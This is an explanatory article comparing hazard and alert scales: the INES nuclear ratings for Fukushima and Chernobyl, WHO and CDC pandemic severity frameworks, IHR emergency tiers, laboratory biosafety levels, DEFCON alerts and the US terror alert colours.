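By these estimates, Chernobyl released between 8 and 14 times as much as Fukushima. NISA said in its announcement that the Fukushima release was about 10% of Chernobyl's. If the scale had continued in steps of ten, Chernobyl would have been a 9 and Fukushima a 7 or an 8.

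### How the late jump was received

Fukushima's rating rose from 5 to 7 because of new data on radiation released in the first days of the crisis, as KUNC's *Fukushima vs Chernobyl still not equal* (2011) explained, but many people took the change to mean that the plant was getting worse. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan expected this misunderstanding. Its *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* (2011) stressed that nothing at the plant had changed and that radiation around it was gradually falling.

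Merrifield thought a higher rating should have come a week or two earlier and that the delay made people more worried. Bellona, an environmental group, reported that some people in the nuclear industry had spoken of large releases for weeks while officials played down the possibility. The government came under pressure after the Nuclear Safety Commission estimated that the reactors had at one stage released 10,000 TBq an hour for several hours, a rate at which a release reaches level 7 in five hours.

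Some people also complained that 7 was too high. Merrifield, who by then worked for a company with nuclear business, wanted Fukushima distinguished from Chernobyl because it had released much less radioactive material, the material had spread less widely, and Japan had evacuated people promptly and kept contaminated food from them. The first two reasons are good arguments for another level above 7. The third conflicts with the purpose of the release criterion, which is to stop a successful evacuation from hiding the size of an accident.

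Under the IAEA's rules, a provisional INES rating is likely to rise later. While an accident is unfolding, raters are supposed to base the rating on what has happened so far, not on what might follow. If the accident gets worse, or if earlier releases come to light, the rating has to go up. Provisional Torino levels usually fall, so people who have learned from asteroid alerts that the first number is probably too high would be wrong to assume the same about a reactor accident.

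### Ratings by national authorities

Each member state appoints a national officer, who submits its ratings to the IAEA's information system. Reporting is voluntary, but the IAEA asks countries to report any event at level 2 or above within 24 hours if possible, along with lesser events that attract international interest. The IAEA circulates and publishes the ratings but does not decide them. Its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011) says only that the agency "can confirm" that NISA had submitted a provisional level 7 rating.

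The operator of a plant does not choose its INES ratings, so they are not quite self-assigned. But a government may own the plant, depend on its electricity or have assured the public that it was safe. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, list complaints that INES scores are not objective and may serve as public relations. They also point out that the IAEA both promotes and regulates nuclear energy, and that it publishes no historical database of ratings. Sorkhabi (2012), in *Gauging nuclear disasters*, adds that accidents are often rated long after they happen.

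Wheatley and colleagues compiled 174 nuclear accidents and incidents from 1946 to 2014 and found INES scores for only 72 of them, including 74% of the events in Western Europe but only 26% in Asia and 20% in North America. After 1980, INES scores fell more sharply than the cost of the damage. This may be a sign of under-rating, as they suggest, but the gaps in the data make it hard to tell whether governments rate events too low or whether the events with known scores are unusual.

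There is stronger evidence that the Fukushima rating was delayed than that it was false. A 5 was correct for the core damage NISA had assessed. But each level spans a factor of ten, so a rough estimate of the release would have been enough to raise the rating, and the manual allows provisional ratings when only a rough estimate is available.

The IAEA replies to such criticism that INES is a tool for communication. It says countries should not use the scale to decide on emergency action, and should not use it to compare their safety records, partly because they report minor events differently. Japan followed the advice on emergency action. It had evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres well before the level 7 rating. On 11 April, the day before the rating was announced, it said it would also evacuate places farther away where people might receive more than 20 millisieverts over the next year.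 The government based that decision on expected doses and would presumably have made the same one at level 5.

This rebuts the charge that a late rating endangers people, but the delay was still a failure of communication. The scale's only purpose is to inform the public, so there is little else to judge it on. The IAEA itself warns that without prompt information, speculation by the media and the public will lead to confusion.

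### Smythe's magnitude scale

In 2011 David Smythe, a geophysicist, proposed replacing INES with a scale modelled on earthquake magnitude. Smythe, in *Nuclear accidents*, calls the IAEA "essentially a trade association" and complains that its manual never uses the words "catastrophe" or "disaster". The Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale (NAMS) has a simple formula:

M = log10(20 × R)

R is the release to the atmosphere in terabecquerels (TBq) of iodine-131 equivalent, calculated as it is for INES. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times the release, and the scale has no upper limit. The factor of 20 keeps magnitudes close to INES levels, although the level 7 threshold of 50,000 TBq corresponds to a magnitude of 6.

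Chernobyl's release of 5.4 million TBq gives log10(108 million), or 8.0, the same as Smythe's value. For Fukushima, the Japanese estimates of April 2011 give 6.9 or 7.1. Smythe's figure is 7.5, which implies a release of about 1.6 million TBq, more than four times NISA's estimate. All three values still place Fukushima below Chernobyl, whereas INES rates both accidents at level 7.

Smythe puts Three Mile Island at 7.9, above Fukushima and almost level with Chernobyl. That score would require a release of about 4 million terabecquerels. But the IAEA infers from the small doses around the plant that the release was far below the threshold for level 4, which is tens of terabecquerels.

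Smythe gives two explanations for the high value. One is that, as with earthquakes, magnitude does not measure impact. The other is that the US government and courts suppressed evidence of the accident's severity. Smythe cites studies by Steve Wing and colleagues that found raised cancer levels in the years after the accident.

The earthquake comparison is weak here, because the iodine factors already adjust for how harmful each substance is, and people lived near the plant. Noble gases cannot explain the number either if Smythe used the INES factors, under which they count as zero. The value therefore depends on the claim that the official record is wrong by a factor of many thousands. Raised cancer levels would be a reason to re-examine the doses, but they are poor evidence for a release of this size.

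Kyshtym, a waste tank explosion in the Soviet Union, raises a similar doubt. Smythe gives it a magnitude of 7.3, which implies a release of about a million terabecquerels. The manual's example puts the release at 20,500 terabecquerels, a magnitude of 5.6. The difference matters because Smythe found a gap between four catastrophes with magnitudes above 7 and all the other accidents, which reached 5.2 at most. Smythe suggests that accidents may run out of control once they pass a certain size, and expects one such catastrophe every 12 to 15 years. With the IAEA's figures for Three Mile Island and Kyshtym, only Chernobyl and Fukushima remain above the gap, which lowers the rate to one catastrophe every 30 years, the same as for level 7 accidents on INES.

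NAMS also cannot rate near misses. The formula is undefined when R is zero, so neither Davis-Besse nor the reactor cooled with fire pumps would appear on the scale. NAMS leaves out releases into the sea as well, such as the contaminated water that flowed from Fukushima into the Pacific.

### Counting the cost

Wheatley and colleagues compared accidents in dollars instead. They added up destroyed property, emergency work, clean-up, evacuation, lost production, fines and legal claims, and counted each death as a loss of $6 million. The results rank the best-known accidents very differently:

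| Accident | INES | NAMS | Cost in 2013 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima | 7 | 7.5 | $166 billion |
| Chernobyl | 7 | 8.0 | $32 billion |
| Three Mile Island | 5 | 7.9 | $2.8 billion |
| Kyshtym | 6 | 7.3 | $2.4 billion |

They then fitted a line through the INES levels and the logarithms of the costs:

log10(cost in millions) = 0.64 + 0.43 × INES level

On this line, each level multiplies the cost by about 2.7, not by 10. A typical level 7 accident would cost about $4.5 billion. Fukushima cost far more, which would put it at level 10.6, and Chernobyl's cost would put it at about level 9. The costs of level 3 and level 4 events were not statistically different.

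The finding that Fukushima should be "between 10 and 11" is based on the accident's cost, which Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge INES does not measure. It does not mean that the accident released a thousand times more radioactive material than a level 7, or that it was worse for people's health than Chernobyl. Costs also depend on the price of land, the standard of clean-up and how many people a government decides to move. An evacuation lowers the doses but raises the cost, so a government that does more to protect people may appear to have had a worse accident.

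Costs are useful to insurers and to anyone deciding whether to build a reactor, but they take years to add up and would not help in the first weeks of an accident. An estimate of the release can be ready much sooner. INES is meant to put events in perspective, so it is a weakness that the scale has no level above 7, even though another level would not have changed the evacuation. The simplest remedy is to publish the iodine equivalent of the release beside the level. NISA did this on 12 April 2011, giving a figure of 370,000 terabecquerels with the level 7 rating, although the level is easier to fit into a headline.

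## Pandemic phases and severity frameworks

An INES rating rises with the harm an event caused or nearly caused. In 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) rated influenza pandemics by geographic spread instead. The top level of its scale, phase 6, meant that a new virus was causing outbreaks in more than one part of the world, regardless of how deadly it was.

### The six phases and the swine flu of 2009

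WHO divides the world into six regions, and the upper phases depended on how many countries and regions a virus had reached:

| Phase | Situation |
|---|---|
| 1 | No influenza virus circulating in animals is known to infect people |
| 2 | An animal virus has infected people |
| 3 | The virus causes scattered cases or small clusters, but does not spread easily between people |
| 4 | The virus spreads between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community |
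| 5 | Such outbreaks occur in at least two countries of one region |
| 6 | They also occur in at least one country of another region |

Each phase came with a list of steps for governments to take, so it was closer to a readiness level than to a hazard rating. WHO had a good reason to leave severity out, because epidemiologists can see within days where a virus is spreading but may need weeks or months to find out how deadly it is. Manufacturers take about six months to produce a new influenza vaccine, so they can't wait for a reliable death rate before they start.

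A new H1N1 virus, commonly known as swine flu, appeared in Mexico and the United States in the spring of 2009. WHO moved to phase 4 on 27 April, to phase 5 two days later and to phase 6 on 11 June, when laboratories had confirmed nearly 30,000 cases in 74 countries. When she announced phase 6, Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, described the pandemic as moderate in severity, which the phase number did not indicate.

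WHO's declaration of phase 6 also activated contracts that several European governments had signed with vaccine makers. Britain had arranged in 2007 for up to 132 million doses, enough to vaccinate everyone in the country twice. Many governments had also tied their pandemic plans to the phases, and had written those plans with H5N1 bird flu in mind, which had killed more than half of its known patients. Swine flu turned out to be far milder, and much of the vaccine went unused. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than one in ten of its people.

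Critics suspected that drug companies had influenced the declaration. IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) reported that they accused WHO of rewriting its guidance in April 2009 to remove references to severity, which WHO denied. The phase definitions had not required severe disease before 2009 either. But the accusation looked plausible because, in May 2009, WHO changed a web page that had described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths.

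WHO asked an outside committee led by Harvey Fineberg, the president of the US Institute of Medicine, to investigate. The committee's preliminary report cleared WHO of malfeasance, according to IP-Watch's *Committee Nears Final Review Of WHO Performance On H1N1 Pandemic* (2011). According to Cheng's *WHO's response to swine flu pandemic flawed* (2011), the committee thought WHO had performed well in many ways, but it called the pandemic definition and phases "needlessly complex" and criticised WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret. This secrecy made it harder for WHO to answer the suspicions about industry.

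In the preface to the committee's final report, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (WHO, 2011), Fineberg wrote "We were lucky this time" and warned that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. The committee recommended simpler phases and a proper way to measure severity. In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four broader ones and advised countries to act on their own risk assessments rather than the global phase.

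WHO took most of the blame, but the governments had chosen the trigger in their contracts. How far a virus has spread is a reasonable basis for starting vaccine production, which has to begin early, but a poor one for deciding how many doses to buy, because that also depends on how dangerous the disease is.

### The Pandemic Severity Index

When swine flu arrived, the United States already had a severity scale, the Pandemic Severity Index, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had introduced in February 2007. CDC director Julie Gerberding said planners had modelled it on hurricane categories, which Americans remembered well after Katrina. "We have embedded in our minds different levels of severity," she said, according to CIDRAP's *HHS ties pandemic mitigation advice to severity*.

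The index had five categories, which depended on the case fatality ratio, the share of people with the illness who die of it. Each category came with a projected death toll and with advice on measures such as school closures:

| Category | Case fatality ratio | Projected US deaths | School closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1% | Under 90,000 | Generally not recommended |
| 2 | 0.1% to 0.5% | 90,000 to 450,000 | Consider, for up to 4 weeks |
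| 3 | 0.5% to 1% | 450,000 to 900,000 | Consider, for up to 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1% to 2% | 900,000 to 1.8 million | Recommended, for up to 12 weeks |
| 5 | 2% or more | 1.8 million or more | Recommended, for up to 12 weeks |

The projections assume that 30% of the population falls ill. In a country of 300 million people, that is 90 million patients, and a fatality rate of 0.1% would mean 90,000 deaths. According to California Healthline's *Flu Outbreak Plans Draw on Warning Model Used for Hurricanes*, the 1918 influenza killed 2.2% of those infected in the United States and would have been a category 5, while the 1957 and 1968 pandemics would each have been a category 2.

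The Pandemic Severity Index was more actionable than the WHO phases. In a category 1 pandemic, a mayor only had to make antiviral drugs available where possible and ask sick people to stay at home, while a category 4 required finding childcare for three months. But the categories depended on the fatality ratio, which nobody can measure properly until a pandemic is well under way, whereas hurricane forecasters can measure wind while a storm is still at sea.

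### Why early fatality ratios mislead

Suppose a new influenza virus makes 100,000 people ill in a city and kills 30 of them. The fatality ratio is 0.03%, well inside category 1. Most of the patients stay in bed for a few days and never see a doctor, so the health department learns only of those who take a test, who tend to be the sickest. If it hears of every death, the category depends on how many of the other cases it finds:

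| Share of cases found | Known cases | Deaths | Apparent fatality ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 30 | 0.03% | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 30 | 0.3% | 2 |
| 1 in 25 | 4,000 | 30 | 0.75% | 3 |
| 1 in 50 | 2,000 | 30 | 1.5% | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 5 |

The same outbreak can therefore get any rating on the scale.

The second row is close to what happened in the United States in 2009. *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics* (Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2013) reports that confirmed cases in the first few weeks implied a fatality ratio of 0.3%, about ten times the later estimate. If 30% of people fall ill, as the index assumes, a ratio of 0.3% means 270,000 deaths. The paper's final figures are an illness rate of 20% and a fatality ratio of 0.02%, which give about 12,000 deaths in a population of 309 million.

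In early May 2009, the CDC advised schools with a confirmed case to close for up to two weeks. It withdrew the advice within days, once the illness looked milder, but hundreds of schools had already closed.

Early in an epidemic, missed cases make the ratio of deaths to cases too high, but the delay between illness and death makes it too low. If cases double every week and patients die two weeks after falling ill, today's deaths come from a time when there were a quarter as many cases. Dividing them by today's cases gives a ratio that is a quarter of what it should be. The two errors can partly cancel out, but health officials can't count on that because they don't know early on how many cases they are missing.

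### Severity and transmissibility on separate axes

CDC's *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (2017) replaced the index with the Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework, which Reed and colleagues at CDC had developed. The framework gives a pandemic one score for clinical severity (how sick it makes people) and another for transmissibility (how easily it spreads). Each score combines several measures so that the result doesn't depend on a single inaccurate one.

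The assessment has two stages. In the first few weeks, when data are poor, officials only decide whether each score is nearer the low or the high end of past influenza. This puts the pandemic in one of four quadrants:

| | Lower severity | Higher severity |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher transmissibility** | B: reduce spread, and prepare for absences from schools and workplaces | D: treat all patients early, and reduce spread |
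| **Lower transmissibility** | A: similar to seasonal influenza | C: treat all patients early, and reduce spread |

Transmissibility counts as high if, for example, more than 20% of the people who live with a patient catch the disease, or if the basic reproduction number (R0) is about 1.8 or more. R0 is the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. Severity counts as high if the fatality ratio could be above 1% or if more than 10% of patients might need a hospital bed. Reed and colleagues set the midpoint for the fatality ratio ten times higher than in the later stage because the early ratio in 2009 had been about ten times too high. This corrects for the average error they expect, but it could still make a virus seem deadlier than it is if the virus is harder to detect than the one in 2009.

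Once better data arrive, officials score transmissibility from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 7, using the median score across the available measures. In the 2009 pandemic, for example, R0 was 1.4, 20% of the population had symptoms, 13% of household contacts fell ill, and influenza-like illness accounted for 7% of doctor visits at the peak. Each figure scores 3, so transmissibility is 3. The fatality ratio of 0.02% and the 4.7% ratio of deaths to hospital admissions both score 2, so severity is 2.

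The 1918 pandemic is in the top right corner of the chart, where the scores for transmissibility and severity are both highest. Reed and colleagues group the 1968 pandemic with those of 1957 and 2009, near the top but further left. Those three spread more easily than seasonal influenza but were at most moderately more severe than some recent seasons.

Officials can also score age groups separately. In the 2009 pandemic, 26% of people under 18 had symptoms but only 0.005% of those patients died, which gives scores of 5 for transmissibility and 1 for severity. Among people over 65, 15% had symptoms and 0.18% of those patients died, which gives scores of 2 and 4. The overall scores, 3 for transmissibility and 2 for severity, describe neither group. Separate scores are more useful for planning, because schools need to prepare for many absences and nursing homes for a few very sick residents.

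### The case for two numbers

The expected number of deaths is the population multiplied by the illness rate and the fatality ratio, so planners could turn the two scores back into one number. Consider two imaginary pandemics in the United States of 2010:

| | Pandemic X | Pandemic Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who fall ill | 10% | 30% |
| Case fatality ratio | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Patients | 31 million | 93 million |
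| Deaths | 185,000 | 185,000 |
| Pandemic Severity Index | 3 | 2 |
| Transmissibility and severity scores | 1 and 6 | 5 and 4 |

A scale based on expected deaths would rate X and Y the same. The old index would rate X higher, because it assumed that every pandemic makes 30% of people ill. Hospitals and employers could not learn what to expect from either rating. In Y, three times as many people miss work and school, so employers need plans for absent staff. In X, each patient is three times as likely to die, so early treatment saves more lives per dose. Riley, Ben-Nun and colleagues (2015), in *Early Characterization of the Severity and Transmissibility of Pandemic Influenza*, also expect severity and transmissibility to determine the main decisions about the response.

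Reed and colleagues coloured the background of their chart by expected deaths, from blue through yellow to red, so a reader who wants only the overall toll can look at the colour. This is better than leaving the toll out, but the pair of scores is still harder to use in a headline than a hurricane category. "Severity 2, transmissibility 3" means little to someone who doesn't know that one scale ends at 7 and the other at 5. The framework is mainly useful to health departments.

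### COVID-19 on a scale made for influenza

Reed and colleagues fitted their scores to past influenza, but others applied them to COVID-19. In April 2020 the Brazilian researchers André Freitas, Marcelo Napimoga and Maria Rita Donalisio used Chinese data from up to 11 February to give the disease a transmissibility score of 5 and a severity score between 4 and 7. Even the lowest severity score put it among the worst pandemics since 1918.

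Uncounted cases partly explain the wide severity range. By 11 February, 1,023 of 44,672 confirmed patients in China had died, or 2.3%, which scores a 7. If doctors had missed no deaths but found only one case in five, the true ratio would have been 0.46%, a 5, or 0.23%, a 4, if they had found one in ten. This uncertainty would hardly have mattered in the first stage. The crude ratio of 2.3% is above the 1% midpoint, and most early estimates put R0 at 2 or more, so COVID-19 would have been in quadrant D in February 2020, a month before most Western countries closed their schools.

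The transmissibility scale, however, gives its top score of 5 to every disease with an R0 of about 1.8 or more, which is high for influenza but not for a coronavirus. Later variants of the virus spread much more easily than the original but would have received the same score.

### WHO's severity assessment

WHO developed its own method, the Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment, after the 2009 pandemic. It covers transmissibility and the seriousness of the disease, and adds a third indicator, the impact on health care. CDC's framework compares a pandemic with fixed values from American history, whereas countries that use WHO's method mostly compare each indicator with their own recent past.

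*Implementing the World Health Organization Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment framework* (Pung and Lee, 2019) describes how Singapore applied the framework. Every week the health ministry collected data from eight hospitals, 50 clinics and the national laboratory. It set alert thresholds for transmissibility and seriousness at the 70th and 90th percentiles of the previous two years' data, and used fixed values for impact. About ten of the 104 weeks in those two years would have been above the 90th-percentile threshold.

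Local thresholds partly solve the problem of missed cases. If Singapore's clinics always detect one case in twenty, this year's count is still comparable with last year's. The health ministry also uses the system every season, so its staff don't have to learn it during a pandemic. But the comparison between years fails if many more people than usual seek a test, as they did in 2009. Percentiles also stop at 100, so a bad season and a catastrophe may get the same rating if both are worse than anything in the past two years. CDC's fixed scores are better for telling those apart and for comparing countries.

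### All-or-nothing emergencies

WHO's main alarm for diseases of all kinds has no scores. Its director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country. The event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated response. Before deciding, the director-general consults the affected country and normally a committee of outside experts. WHO declared the first such emergency, for swine flu, in April 2009, seven weeks before it raised its pandemic alert to phase 6.

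A yes-or-no alarm is hard to misread, but it gives officials a reason to wait. A declaration can lead other countries to close their borders or stop buying the affected country's exports, even when WHO advises against it. If the only alternative is "no emergency", a committee with weak evidence may prefer to postpone its decision. In January 2020, WHO's committee split over whether COVID-19 was an emergency and suggested an intermediate level of alert. WHO declared the emergency a week later.

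*Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports a broader criticism from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which published a report on mpox in October 2026. Helen Clark, the panel's co-chair, said that by the time of a declaration "we're already acting too late for so many people". Mpox had caused outbreaks in Africa for over 50 years before WHO declared an emergency in 2022. In 2023 cases were rising in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and a new variant was spreading through sexual contact, but WHO did not make its second declaration until August 2024.

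A lower level of alert in 2023 might have helped, but only if governments had acted on it. Even the full emergency declared in 2022 did not get vaccines to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the centre of the epidemic, while wealthier countries vaccinated their own people. The panel therefore considers clinics and research in the affected communities more important than faster alerts.

### The new "pandemic emergency"

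The regulations now have a second level. WHO's member states adopted amendments in June 2024 that came into force on 19 September 2025. The United States and a few other countries rejected them and are not bound by them, as South Centre (2025) explains. European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the text, which defines a "pandemic emergency" as an international emergency over a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

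- The disease has spread widely to and within several countries.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems to respond.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, including to travel and trade.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and societies.

For the first three conditions, a high risk is enough, so WHO could declare a pandemic emergency before the hospitals are full.

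In January 2020 the committee wanted a level below an international emergency, for use while the evidence was still weak, but the new level is above it. Negotiators had discussed a lower level, called an "early action alert", but dropped it. The amendments attach few separate duties to the higher level. The director-general must issue recommendations and help countries get vaccines and other supplies in any international emergency, whether or not it is a pandemic emergency.

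WHO considered using the new tier for an Ebola epidemic in May 2026, but by the end of November it had not declared a pandemic emergency for any disease. The Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine, was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and had reached Uganda. On 17 May, when the Congolese province of Ituri had eight laboratory-confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency (WHO, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026).

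Tedros pointed out in a briefing on 20 May that he was the first director-general to declare an emergency before convening the committee (WHO, 2026). The committee agreed with both decisions two days after the declaration. The response was quick once doctors had identified the virus, but the virus had already been circulating undetected for some time, and no alert level could have changed that.

Tedros again decided against declaring a pandemic emergency in August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, a crude fatality ratio of 48.9%, and that Tedros kept the international emergency in place the next day. The level was the same for eight confirmed cases as for more than 11,000, although more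 testing accounted for part of the increase.

WHO's separate risk ratings were more informative in this case than the single word "emergency". At the May briefing, Tedros rated the risk high for the affected countries and their region, and low globally. A traveller in Europe and a nurse in Ituri could each find the rating that applied to them.

The extra level has also made the old one easier to misread. In May 2026, Health Policy Watch, a global health news site, correctly called the international emergency WHO's second-highest level of alert. Cullinan's October article on the same site called it the highest.

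## Biosafety levels, DEFCON and the US terror alert colours

WHO wrote its pandemic phases as a schedule of preparations, but many people read them as a rating of danger. Biosafety levels for laboratories and DEFCON levels for US forces are also sets of instructions. By contrast, the colours that the US government used for terrorism alerts from 2002 to 2011 rated the danger, but the public had to guess how to respond.

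### Biosafety levels and risk groups

The US manual on laboratory safety, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, dates back to 1984. It defines four biosafety levels (BSL), each of which combines working practices, safety equipment and building design. As the trade magazine Lab Manager explains, each level adds to the requirements of the one below. In shortened form:

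| Level | Practices and equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Basic good practice at an open bench, such as washing hands | An ordinary laboratory with a sink |
| BSL-2 | Restricted access; work that could splash or create a fine mist takes place in a biosafety cabinet, which filters the air | Self-closing doors and an eyewash station |
| BSL-3 | All open work with the microbe takes place in a cabinet | Two sets of doors, and air that flows inwards |
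| BSL-4 | Sealed cabinets, or full-body suits with their own air supply | A separate building or isolated zone with filtered exhaust |

Unlike biosafety levels, which describe containment, risk groups rate the hazard of the microbes themselves. Virginia Tech's *Risk Groups and Biosafety Levels* defines the groups by the risk a microbe poses to a healthy adult. Microbes in group 1 don't make healthy adults ill, while those in group 4 cause serious or fatal diseases that doctors usually can't prevent or treat.

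Risk groups and biosafety levels are easy to confuse because both run from 1 to 4 and the numbers often match. Ebola virus, for example, is in risk group 4, and researchers grow it in BSL-4 laboratories. But Virginia Tech warns that the risk group alone does not determine the biosafety level, which also depends on the experiment.

### One virus at two levels

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a technician could test a patient's swab for SARS-CoV-2 at BSL-2, but CDC guidance called for a BSL-3 laboratory to grow the virus. Another guide, *Consideration for handling potential SARS-CoV-2 samples*, also called for BSL-3 when infecting animals with it.

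The two laboratories handled the same virus but did different work with it. A swab contains a limited amount of virus, and a test uses only part of it. Growing the virus in cells multiplies it, so a spill could expose someone to a much larger dose. Routine steps such as pipetting and centrifuging samples can also put droplets into the air unnoticed.

In December 2024, CDC's *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for working with SARS-CoV-2* (2024) lowered the recommended minimum for growing the virus to BSL-2. The minimum for animal experiments is now the equivalent animal level, ABSL-2. By 2024 most people had some immunity from vaccines or earlier infections, which probably made a laboratory leak less dangerous, although the virus was no less contagious than in 2020. CDC warns laboratories not to apply the new minimum to other coronaviruses.

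These are only minimums. The CDC expects each laboratory to assess its own staff, equipment and procedures with help from biosafety specialists, and to add safeguards for riskier work. Two laboratories could therefore reasonably choose different levels for the same virus. This flexibility also lets a laboratory assign its own level, though it has to pay for a higher one. The manual is advisory, although separate US rules govern some research, such as experiments that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic later borrowed the form of these levels for its AI Safety Levels.

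### DEFCON as a package of orders

DEFCON is short for "defense condition". Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3* traces the system to 1959, when the United States and Canada agreed on five levels after communication mix-ups in a joint air-defence exercise. The levels run from DEFCON 5 for peacetime to DEFCON 1 for imminent war. Strategic Air Command's bombers and missiles spent much of the Cold War at DEFCON 4.

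A change of DEFCON level activates plans that commanders have already written. The change can apply to all US forces or only to one command or region. In August 1976, for example, US forces in Korea went to DEFCON 3 after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in a dispute over trimming a tree.

On 22 October 1962, the day President Kennedy told the public about Soviet missiles in Cuba, US forces went to DEFCON 3 worldwide. A declassified memo published by the National Security Archive includes plans to spread bombers and fighters across more airfields to make them harder to destroy in a single attack. The planners expected the bombers' moves to attract little comment because crews practised them regularly. In Washington, senior officials received pink cards that gave them seats on evacuation helicopters.

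Strategic Air Command then went to DEFCON 2, one step short of the level for general war. Burr and Kimball note in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* (2022) that neither superpower ever again put its nuclear forces on such high alert.

The next worldwide DEFCON change came in October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned that he might act alone to enforce a ceasefire, and US officials feared that he would send troops to Egypt. Late on 24 October, while President Nixon slept, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and a small group of officials agreed to go to DEFCON 3. *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, part of the Pentagon's official history, times the order at 11:41 p.m.

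The order meant different things to different units:

- **Missile crews** closed their blast doors, took launch keys and code cards out of their safes and laid them on the console. This would save a little time if a launch order came.
- **Bomber crews** on Guam prepared more B-52s for take-off, with nuclear weapons on board.
- **A two-man bomber crew** in New Hampshire had to guard its secret war orders until the aircraft was ready. Neither man could leave the other's sight, even to use the toilet, and they had slept less than two hours in 36.
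- **The fleet in the Mediterranean** changed little at first, because it was already following Soviet warships at close range.

Changing the DEFCON level gives many orders at once, which saves time, but a commander who wants only one of them may get the rest as well. On 11 September 2001 the US armed forces went to DEFCON 3 because it was the quickest way to secure the perimeters of military bases, according to Bruce Blair, a Princeton researcher and former missile officer. The change also put bomber and missile bases on short notice, although nuclear weapons were no use against hijacked airliners.

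### The reversed numbers

Someone who knows that a category 5 hurricane is worse than a category 1 will probably read DEFCON backwards. Smithsonian magazine observes that screenwriters often make this mistake. People also speak of a "high" DEFCON when they mean a low number. Even members of the armed forces can be unsure what the levels mean. When the captain of the battleship USS Wisconsin announced DEFCON 2 in January 1991, one officer looked it up in a spy novel.

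DEFCON levels measure the readiness of US forces, but they are sometimes mistaken for a measure of danger. The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025) calls DEFCON both a system of readiness levels and "a ranking of perceived nuclear threat level". Readiness and threat usually rise together, but after the move to DEFCON 3 in 1973, President Nixon and his defense secretary gave different accounts of how close the superpowers had come to war. On 26 October Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told reporters that they had been "very far away from a confrontation". That afternoon Nixon, who was fighting to survive the Watergate scandal, called it the most difficult crisis since Cuba in 1962.

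### When readiness looks like a threat

An opponent who sees bombers being loaded cannot easily tell whether they are meant to deter an attack or start one. The cautious response is to prepare as well, which looks threatening to the first side. Such preparations can also alarm allies. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) describes Canadian officials who worried in 1959 that flights by nuclear-armed American bombers could set off a war.

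In 1973 the officials wanted Moscow to feel threatened. They worried that the Soviets might not notice the alert in time, so they also moved aircraft carriers, recalled 75 B-52s from Guam and alerted an airborne division. The Soviets noticed immediately, and so did the American press. Kissinger had hoped to keep the alert quiet at home, but he learned from the radio that the news was out.

Kissinger thought the alert had worked, but later evidence makes this doubtful. The Pentagon's history calls Brezhnev's warning a bluff and finds that the Soviet Union had no serious plans to intervene, so the alert probably did not prevent an intervention. Burr and Kimball call the alert an overreaction. It also risked escalation, because some of Brezhnev's colleagues wanted to mobilise Soviet forces in reply. Brezhnev refused, preferring to let Nixon "cool down".

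Four years earlier, Nixon had secretly raised the readiness of nuclear forces in the hope that Moscow would put pressure on its ally North Vietnam. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked for actions "discernible to the Soviets, but not threatening in themselves", in an order quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*. The Soviets did not help. Burr and Kimball suggest that Moscow may have found the alert pointless or unconvincing because the United States and the Soviet Union were not in a crisis at the time.

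### Five colours for terrorism

The US government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the 11 September attacks. Its levels were green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). According to the Columbus, Georgia Office of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System*, the levels reflected both the probability of an attack and its potential gravity. The system therefore combined two quantities in one colour, as a risk matrix does, but did not show the public how it combined them.

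The system started at yellow. Officials raised the level eight times:

| Date raised | New level | Where it applied | Time until lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2002 | Orange | Whole country | 14 days |
| 7 February 2003 | Orange | Whole country | 20 days |
| 17 March 2003 | Orange | Whole country | 30 days |
| 20 May 2003 | Orange | Whole country | 10 days |
| 21 December 2003 | Orange | Whole country | 19 days |
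| 1 August 2004 | Orange | Financial firms in New York City, northern New Jersey and Washington | 101 days |
| 7 July 2005 | Orange | Public transport | 36 days |
| 10 August 2006 | Red | Flights from Britain | 3 days, then orange |
| 10 August 2006 | Orange | All other commercial flights | Not lowered |

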